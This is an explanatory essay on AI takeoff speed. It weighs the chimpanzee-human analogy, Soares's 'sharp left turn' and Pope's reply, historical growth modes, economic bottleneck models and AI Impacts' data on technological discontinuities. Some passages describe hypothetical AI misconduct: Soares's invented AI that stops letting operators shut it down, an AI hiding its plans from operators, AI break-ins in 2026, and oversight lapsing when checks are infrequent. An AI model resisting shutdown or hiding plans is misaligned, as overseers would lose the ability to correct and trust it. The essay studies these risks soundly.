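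However, there is only one example of such a jump. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but do not dominate them, so more intelligence doesn't always bring dominance. A defender can reply that dominance begins only above some threshold, but humans are the only evidence for that threshold, and nobody can tell from one case what it consists of.

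### Two observers who had never seen a brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his version of the argument in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans but have never come across intelligence. The Believer thinks that brains with language might design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic had assumed the Believer meant about 50% faster.

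Most of the Skeptic's objections are sensible. He points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. Brains can't direct ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, to make the things they design, so he expects these hominids to do no more than run around the plains in very efficient patterns. He also argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genes, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

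The Believer can't answer most of this. He suggests that learning might build on itself like compound interest, or that a mind might be like a machine that won't fly until it has its last gear, but he admits he doesn't know. His predictions are also far too cautious. The boldest is that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

A reader asked how this differed from a surface analogy. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't, and that if it had proved anything, the debate would have been over. He wrote it to counter the feeling that a forecast must be wrong because it sounds absurd. Another reader called it a brilliant parable about what is possible that has no bearing on what is probable. The argument from the first replicator also shows only what is possible.

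Yudkowsky later made the stronger claim that some small change in design can improve a mind at many things at once. He argued that natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and that chimpanzees have only genes that were useful to chimpanzees and their ancestors. If a few additions to such an animal produced one that could do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, a change of this kind must exist, and AI researchers might find a similar one.

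### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano answered the argument in a 2018 essay on the speed of takeoff. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo quotes the main passage at length and calls the reply influential.

Christiano points out that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on technology, science or building up shared knowledge. Natural selection therefore put little pressure on chimpanzees to become good at these things, and simple changes that would have greatly improved their abilities could have gone unused for millions of years. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors survive, selection could make these easy improvements quickly. Selection also works mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching what they know to the next generation, even when the group gains a great deal.

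AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make useful systems. If a simple change would make a system far better at research, somebody will probably make it as soon as it becomes possible, while the system is still weak and the gain is small. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Sales would not have jumped so suddenly if the company had cared about them from the start.

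Christiano adds that the more probable his explanation is, the less anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that intelligence naturally comes in large jumps, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 50% chance that evolution would have produced the human jump for Christiano's reason. The human jump is then at most twice as probable if intelligence naturally comes in large jumps as it is otherwise, so learning about it should raise their 20% to no more than 33%. If they gave Christiano's explanation only a 10% chance, they could reasonably raise the 20% to as much as 71%.

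Yudkowsky wrote a reply as he read the essay in September 2021 (published with the conversation that followed in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees that developers are aiming at something different from what evolution selected for, and that the path to general ability should therefore look somewhat different. But he thinks Christiano gives no reason why this difference should make progress smooth. He also thinks that explanations invented to excuse a few awkward facts are often improbable to begin with.

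He also denies that a design with most of the right parts will have most of the effect. He asks where to find the "chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon". The Wright brothers built earlier aircraft, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Even a smooth rise in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to behave well because they might catch it, but that reason would disappear once it could hide everything.

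Alexander illustrates how a steady trend can feel like a jump. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the fifth year it goes from 8 to 24, and a few specialists write papers about it. In the seventh it goes from 73 to 219, and society changes completely.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the key issue was the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence, and he referred Christiano to that paper. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky keeps returning to chimpanzees, which someone who wants to replace analogies with a causal model shouldn't do. Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give the example much weight.

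Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about how AI might become powerful. He had emphasized AI that improves itself, but in a dialogue with Ngo shortly before the exchange with Christiano, he says he had overlooked a more boring possibility, that researchers could get powerful abilities just by using thousands more chips. This makes the human precedent somewhat more relevant, because people outdid every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

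### Whether developers would miss an easy improvement

Christiano's reply depends on developers noticing the changes that evolution missed. Ngo split the reply into two questions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He called both estimates very uncertain.

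A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought the answer to Ngo's first question was obvious, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. On the question about developers, Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limitations. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

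A missed idea could matter more in AI than in other technologies, because computing power keeps growing while people overlook it. If an idea makes each chip twice as useful, finding it early gives a small laboratory a small boost. Finding it ten years later, when the laboratory has a thousand times as much computing power, could have a far larger effect. (Ngo allows that the opposite could happen too, if extra computing power substitutes for ideas and so smooths out the gaps between them.)

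Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it directly. They often train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope it becomes good at other things. Abilities that emerge this way are by-products, as science was of evolution, and could appear just as unexpectedly. Christiano's argument is stronger when applied to a product's overall usefulness than to a particular ability nobody measured.

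But people can use an AI long before it has every ability it needs to work alone. An animal with one serious weakness may die of it, whereas a company can give an AI the parts of a job it does well and leave the rest to an employee. Ngo gives this as a natural reason to expect AI's economic value to grow fairly continuously even when researchers overlook large ideas. He concludes that Christiano's argument is plausible but not fully convincing, and says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

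### Culture and individual brainpower

Both sides have mostly assumed that humans succeeded because each of us is much cleverer than a chimpanzee. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture much more of the credit. On his account, our ancestors began to keep and improve what earlier generations had learned. This shared knowledge made large brains and skill at learning from others more valuable, which led to more knowledge, and so on.

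When psychologists gave similar tests to apes and small children, the apes did almost as well on memory and simple physical problems but much worse on learning by imitation. The dates also support Henrich. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago and writing between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had much the same brains as hunters who used stone tools, so a human brain alone isn't enough to produce a technological civilisation.

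Individual ability is probably still necessary. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, have learned some signs but not chemistry. Scientists who make new discoveries use their own reasoning as well as the knowledge they inherited. Culture and individual ability grew together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, accepts that individual humans are far more capable than individual chimpanzees, but thinks that language and cumulative technology matter most. He describes the difference between the two species as a step from zero to one that can't happen again, because a species either has a language in which it can pass on any idea or it doesn't, and humans already have one. This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat that step, but it doesn't show that there are no others. We might not recognize a step we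 haven't taken, just as a chimpanzee would hardly know that it lacked language.

The move to culture could be abrupt even if the abilities behind it improved gradually. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes rapidly more useful as people copy each other more accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt to pass it on. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A species that gets slightly better at copying can therefore keep skills for much longer and has more time to build on them.

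### What the cultural account predicts for AI

Early humans had to create a body of knowledge before anyone could learn from it. Chimpanzees have no such body of knowledge, so the ability to learn from one would give them little advantage. Language models have had an enormous one from the start, since they learn from what people have written. A model that becomes slightly better at learning from text learns a little more from the same text. On the cultural account, a modest increase in a model's size should not produce a jump like the human one, because AI already has the accumulated knowledge that set humans apart.

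On the same account, progress might slow once AI has absorbed most of what people know. AI would then have to discover new things, and would often have to wait for experiments.

But AI systems could also build up a culture of their own, and they have some advantages over people. A computer can copy a model exactly, so a skill one copy has learned doesn't fade as it passes to others. People have to learn each other's results by reading or listening, and they forget a good part of them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for a day on different problems and then trains a new model on the results. If only a tenth of what each copy learned is new and useful to the rest, the new model gains 100 days of experience from one day's work.

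Many AI systems have used little of this advantage. A chatbot that works something out during a conversation usually loses it when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves the result or trains a later model on it. If developers found a reliable way for models to keep and share such lessons, they would remove a limit somewhat like the one that culture removed for humans. The gain would depend on how much useful learning models now lose, which we can't infer from the history of our ancestors.

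Who could share the gains also matters. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson explained early humans' lead much as he explained life's lead over nonliving things. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the new brain because genes don't pass between species, whereas ideas do pass between people. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs traded improvements with each other, a person couldn't install a better algorithm in her own brain. Hanson's point makes it less likely that one AI will get far ahead of all the others. It is less reassuring about humanity losing control to AIs in general, because people, like the chimpanzees, would be unable to acquire the improvements.

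### The sharp left turn

Defenders also use human evolution as a precedent for the claim that AI will pursue goals people did not intend. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, counting those it helps relatives to pass on. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to survive and have children. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they went on enjoying good food and invented condoms, rather than trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible.

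In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares combines this with the argument about ability. He expects an AI at some point to become good at fields far outside its training, such as biotechnology and psychology, much as humans reached the Moon without first evolving to build rockets. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He predicts that the training that made the AI behave well will stop working at the same time, just as sexual desire stopped reliably leading to children once people had contraception.

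He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind. Its AI follows instructions in many games, lets operators remove it from play and gives good answers to moral questions, so its makers think they have solved the problem. Then its abilities suddenly improve. What it learned about reasoning still works in new situations, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, because that would stop it from achieving whatever goal it has.

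Soares explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Arithmetic works the same way for apples and for money, so an AI that learns it from one can use it on the other. He sees nothing that would push an AI's aims towards human aims as strongly. This explanation doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution, so critics who reject the analogy still have to answer it.

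The prediction is hard to test beforehand. Soares says that good behaviour in present systems is not much evidence either way, because he too expects behaviour to improve before the turn. He admits people who are sceptical now may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence, but most readers will have to judge the claim largely by how convincing they find his explanation.

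### Pope's objection

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human abilities happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

Pope points out that evolution and learning work at very different speeds. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans began to pass some of theirs on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, passing on learning caused the sudden progress, and individual brains could have been improving smoothly all along.

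AI companies, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model and relatively little into searching for its design, so Pope sees no enormous amount of wasted learning that a small change could put to use. To reproduce the human jump, he says, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective included nothing about human aims, give it about a billion times as much computation as the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. He compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps, where the explosions would be no evidence about other companies' cars.

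Pope rejects the precedent about goals on similar grounds. Soares treats humanity as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral world and that then behaved differently in the modern one. But a child born today learns from modern surroundings throughout her life, so Pope thinks she is more like a second model trained on new data than an old model in a new situation. If so, the difference between her behaviour and her ancestors' doesn't show what a trained AI will do when its circumstances change.

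Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly, either by speeding up AI research or by seeking out new data to train on. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, though he considers the search for new data riskier, since it could lead an AI away from human values. Seeking out new data also works only where a system can tell its good results from its bad ones. Chess has rules for determining the winner, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but an AI will have no similarly quick way to find out which of two military strategies is better.

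### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks AI that improves AI research is closely analogous to people improving how they teach each other, which Pope credits for the jump in human capabilities. If an AI matched a human researcher and a company could run many copies of it at high speed, it might accelerate research by orders of magnitude. He also argues that if humans had taken millions of years to develop civilisation and had tried mainly to spread their genes, everyone would have found that reassuring, so the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

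Pope answered that the jump to human intelligence was almost certain to happen whether or not intelligence in general tends to jump, because of the way learning was lost during evolution. If the jump was equally likely either way, it can't support either view. He also distinguished a fast takeoff from a sharp left turn, which requires existing safeguards to fail as well.

His reasoning is valid if he is sure of his explanation. Someone who is only 80% confident that evolution would have produced the jump anyway should still treat it as some evidence that intelligence naturally comes in jumps. If she began by giving that a 20% chance, she could end up at about 24%. Mowshowitz is right that this is more than nothing, but it is a much smaller increase than the comparison with chimpanzees seems to justify.

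Pope's account is not completely certain, because animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees watch adults crack nuts, and many songbirds learn their songs from other birds. Passing on learning had been advantageous for a very long time, so Pope's account doesn't fully explain why only humans built so much on it. Language may be the reason. But if humans needed one particular invention, and not a general ability to pass on more, then a sudden change from a single discovery looks more plausible again, for AI as well.

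The precedent about goals is also less clear than the example of condoms suggests. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by the standard of spreading genes, humans have done extremely well. But birth rates in many rich countries have fallen below replacement level. Mowshowitz observes that culture stayed closer to what evolution favoured when it changed slowly. For example, a religious order that forbade its members to have children could only be a small part of society. This fits Soares's worry about rapid change, though most other animals provide no test of it because their circumstances changed slowly.

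The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 are more direct evidence about Soares's prediction than contraception is. They somewhat support his claim that safe behaviour is hard to extend to new situations, but they do not show that good behaviour collapsed because the models' abilities had suddenly grown.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a version of the analogy that avoids some of Pope's objections. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes how Byrnes replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years, so Ev can't correct them as they learn new things and find new ways to get what they want. An AI company doesn't leave its systems alone for nearly that long, but fast systems could do a great deal between inspections. If an AI did research 100 times as fast as people, a supervisor who checked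 on it once a week would have almost two years of work to review each time.

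## Past accelerations in economic growth

Economic history is a closer precedent for AI than evolution, which nobody directed and whose changes took millions of years. Inventions are a closer precedent still, but a jump in a single technology seldom changes the pace of anything else, whereas economic growth has sped up across much of the world on a few occasions. People brought about these accelerations, and scholars have estimated their size. Robin Hanson relied on this record in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others have since used it to argue that a further acceleration would fit the historical pattern.

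### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, but people lived close to subsistence until recent centuries, so population is a rough guide to output. Hanson found that three growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant rate, matched the 54 data points with an average error of 1.7%.

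| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

If the next step is of similar size, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to roughly 9 days (dividing by 246) or 16 days (dividing by 144). Even at the slower rate, output would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson also counted the evolution of larger animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. Growth became about 152 times faster between that mode and hunting, and another step of that size would give a doubling time of 15 days.

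These figures agree well, but only for this curve. Hanson also fitted a curve with four modes, which matched the data almost as closely (1.8%) and implied a next doubling time of anywhere between 18 days and four years.

The 6.3 years is also an estimate of where growth was heading. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he assumed that industry was still slowly taking over. On his curve, the old and new modes would contribute equally in 2020, and output would by then be doubling about every 12.5 years. Growth did not accelerate as the curve predicted. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

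In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson used the 15-year doubling time with speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. He gave the next doubling time as a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Even three months would be far shorter than any doubling time in the historical record.

The method is worse at predicting when the next growth mode will arrive. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976, and if it had lasted for as many as hunting, in 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Hanson tested the method by fitting the curve only to data from before 1900. He got almost the same doubling time for industry, but the date when it became dominant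 moved from 2020 to 2060.

Hanson has been fairly modest about this forecast. According to a later abstract of his paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the magazine article opened too boldly, because the published version had "expect" where his last draft had "may".

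Hanson also proposes a mechanism for faster growth in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can often double their stock of equipment within weeks or months, but equipment is of little use without workers, who take decades to raise and train. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could double every month or so. This argument doesn't depend on the ancient figures, and the condition to watch for is machines that can replace nearly all human workers.

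### Who would gain

In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson used the same history to predict how widely the gains would spread. Farming and industry spread gains much less unequally than the origin of life did, and he again attributed this mainly to ideas passing between rivals. Competitors also bought each other's products, so a leader's success benefited its suppliers. He therefore expected the next growth mode to grow out of the whole economy rather than one laboratory.

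Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It was years ahead of everyone else and had a plan for improving itself, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users, which no small team can supply.

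Yudkowsky thought farming was too low a standard for comparison. He argued that human brains and Engelbart's team fared differently because their output fed back into their own abilities at different speeds. He also objected to extending a trend after its cause has changed. Engineers with human brains sustained Moore's law for decades. If minds a million times faster replaced them, he would expect chips to improve faster, though he wouldn't say by how much. Hanson granted a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series would not continue roughly as before.

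Yudkowsky's objection weakens Hanson's numerical estimates more than his prediction that growth will speed up, since both men expect faster minds to produce faster growth. On the question of how local the change would be, Engelbart's work is a good example of a self-improving project that failed, but his tools still depended on people to do the thinking. An AI that did its own research would not have that limit.

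Slower leaders are also only partly reassuring, because farmers displaced most of the world's hunters without any single village conquering the planet. In his magazine article, Hanson expected that if machines could do everything, wages would collapse and people who owned land or machine businesses would become extremely rich. He thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, but he also expected fast machine minds to hold key positions of authority and push aside slow human committees and regulators. If that became permanent, it would meet the second half of the definition of a catastrophic AI forecast, even if nobody had taken over by force.

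### A single accelerating curve

Other researchers see one curve that has been bending upwards all along. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people have more ideas, and that better ideas allow the land to feed more people, so population should grow faster as it gets larger. Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to world output. Leaving out the random shocks, his equation is roughly:

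growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the world economy, and *s* and *B* are constants estimated from the data. If *B* is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage every year. If *B* is above zero, growth is superexponential: the percentage rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The estimate of *B* is about 1 from Kremer's population data and 0.55 from Roodman's output data since 10,000 BC.

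A curve like this reaches infinity on a definite date. When *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. The infinitely many doublings still to come would together take only about 41 years, so output would become infinite in 2060. In general, an economy of size *y* would become infinite in 1/(*s* × *B* × *y*^*B*) years. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, probably because recent growth has been slower than his curve implies.

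In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. The feedback loop had broken because people began having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more people.

AI could restore the feedback loop. A company can spend its revenue on chips and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting for the population to grow. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for workers. Physics rules out infinite output, so Roodman takes his result to mean that output may rise enormously, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends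 on, and that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Hanson had tried fitting a smooth curve to his data, but it had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. His three growth modes fitted far better, though they also had more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. Roodman also found some evidence for jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it assigned only about a 10% chance to output as high as that of 1820.

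The two readings differ most in how much warning people would get. On a smooth curve, growth rises noticeably for decades before it becomes extreme. In an illustration by Hanson, a new growth mode first visibly affects the economy in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### The quality of the ancient figures

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the record supports either curve. He tested and rejected the hypothesis that growth had been roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history. He argued that the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. In his view, Kremer's main results establish only that population growth has increased at some point, which was already known. He also cited radiocarbon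 evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

The oldest figures are based on very little data. Hanson's doubling time for hunters comes from little more than three population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million in 750,000 BC, and about four million when farming began. Changing the first estimate to 100,000 would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 370,000 years.

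In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis, because rejecting a *B* of exactly 1 does not rule out 0.55, and any value above zero still leads to infinity. He added that nobody can say which curve fits better without first stating what kind of errors to expect, a step missing from most of this literature. But he accepted that growth may have come in episodes, and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to an argument in words.

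Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a smooth curve was that growth in each era was a hard-to-describe mess below some rough upper limit. That seems the safest reading, and it removes any reason to trust a date like 2047 or a doubling time of 16 days. Growth is still far faster now than it was 10,000 years ago, and few people foresaw the increases. Anyone without a trusted theory of why they happened should give some probability to another increase.

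### How long present growth can last

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that present growth can't be normal, whatever happened in antiquity. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse, and that people should not be surprised if something wild happens soon.

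Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* reports that some readers found this claim too obvious to need arguing. Others asked why growth should need more atoms when people could keep improving the quality of life with better ideas. But ideas would have to make each atom worth more than everything people now produce in a year, which is hard to imagine.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the limit, it is 82 centuries away. If growth were equally likely to end in any of those centuries, the chance that it ends in this century would be about 1.2%. The limit also doesn't make an explosion more likely than a slowdown. If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate shrinks by a hundredth each year, to 1.98%, then 1.96%, and so on, output gradually levels off at about seven times today's.

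Slowing growth may already be the normal pattern. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and equipment, tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% a year at first but only 1% after fifty years. After 8,200 years it is 165 times its starting level, an increase too small to be limited by the number of atoms available.

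Karnofsky calls an explosion "right on trend", but that claim depends on the long record of acceleration. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he describes that record as only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". His argument about atoms is a good answer to someone who thinks 2% growth is a law of nature, but it gives no reason to expect the change within a lifetime.

### Whether AI could speed up growth again

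Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts ranging from growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade to an extra 0.12% a year. The lower figure is based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only small gains because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from.

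The argument for explosive growth starts from full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops in which research speeds up other research and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

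Sceptics answer that an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest link. A failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, however good its other parts were. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on a related puzzle. People today have about 100 million times more computing power on their desks than the best machines of the early 1970s had, but they aren't 100 million times more productive.

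Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would grow if some tasks were done infinitely well while the rest stayed as they are. The increase depends on those tasks' share of the economy, *S*, and on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *S*)) to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

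| Work done infinitely well | Share of US output | Gain if *σ* = 0.25 | Gain if *σ* = 0.5 | Gain if *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | One third | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, near the pessimistic end. They simulate an economy in which automation spreads and speeds up research. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

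The historical part of this work relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly past tasks became automated, a weak point that the researchers themselves call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In the slow scenario, the simulated growth paths were indistinguishable for the first 75 years whether full automation was eventually possible or some tasks stayed permanently out of reach. No one could therefore tell from ordinary growth figures in the 2030s whether a growth explosion was coming.

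An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies, without involving the whole economy, but those companies have their own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, computing power and data. AI can propose experiments quickly, but it still needs chips to run them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used ten years of data from four leading companies to try to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The two versions of their calculation gave opposite answers.

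Better models alone may not be enough either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI systems as a population of researchers. If they become more capable but each still needs just as much compute to run, their number stays fixed, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. Sustained acceleration also requires efficiency gains, so that the same chips can run more of them.

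*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) emphasises that physical work outside the laboratory may stay expensive to automate after thinking has become cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the last bottleneck will be people checking what AI has done, even if that is only 1% of the work. However, a company in a race can remove this bottleneck by checking less, which would speed up growth but reduce control over AI.

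Bottlenecks are a strong argument against the world economy doubling every two weeks in the near future, but a weaker one against catastrophe, which doesn't require growth to speed up first. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expects growth of about 5% a year to continue until everyone dies within seconds. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may even make the dangers arrive sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly all the weak links, whereas someone using AI to get into the financial system or a virology laboratory would need to break only one.

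## Counting sudden jumps in the history of technology

The world economy has accelerated only a few times, but individual technologies supply many more cases. The research group AI Impacts collected records of such things as building heights, message speeds and explosive power to find out how often progress gets far ahead of its earlier trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) reports ten events that clearly caused a discontinuity of more than a century's progress, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. Its main authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*.

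### How AI Impacts measured a discontinuity

The researchers asked people for examples and gathered about ninety suggestions. They offered between $50 and $500 for good ones, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. To investigate a suggestion, they looked for a metric they could follow over time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the choice with the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. One could measure the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or even the number of injuries. The choice depended heavily on which figures the researchers could find. They never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

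For each new record in a trend, they took three steps:

1. They judged whether earlier progress looked linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), and calculated its average rate.
2. They worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented.
3. They subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's normal progress arrives in one day, the discontinuity is zero, because the century of lull is subtracted too.

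AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it represented at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "moderate" if it represented between 10 and 100. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with an established trend. When the data are sparse or erratic, it isn't very surprising for the next point to land far from the trend line.

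### The results

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. The sizes in this table come from the project's other pages.

| Event | Date | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
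| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Same as above | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
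| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The project's pages give several different totals, mostly because they count different things. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. One event can cause discontinuities in several trends, as the 1919 flight did by breaking the speed records for both passengers and military payloads. So the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten. Of the other 53 events, five caused moderate but robust discontinuities and 48 caused no robust ones.

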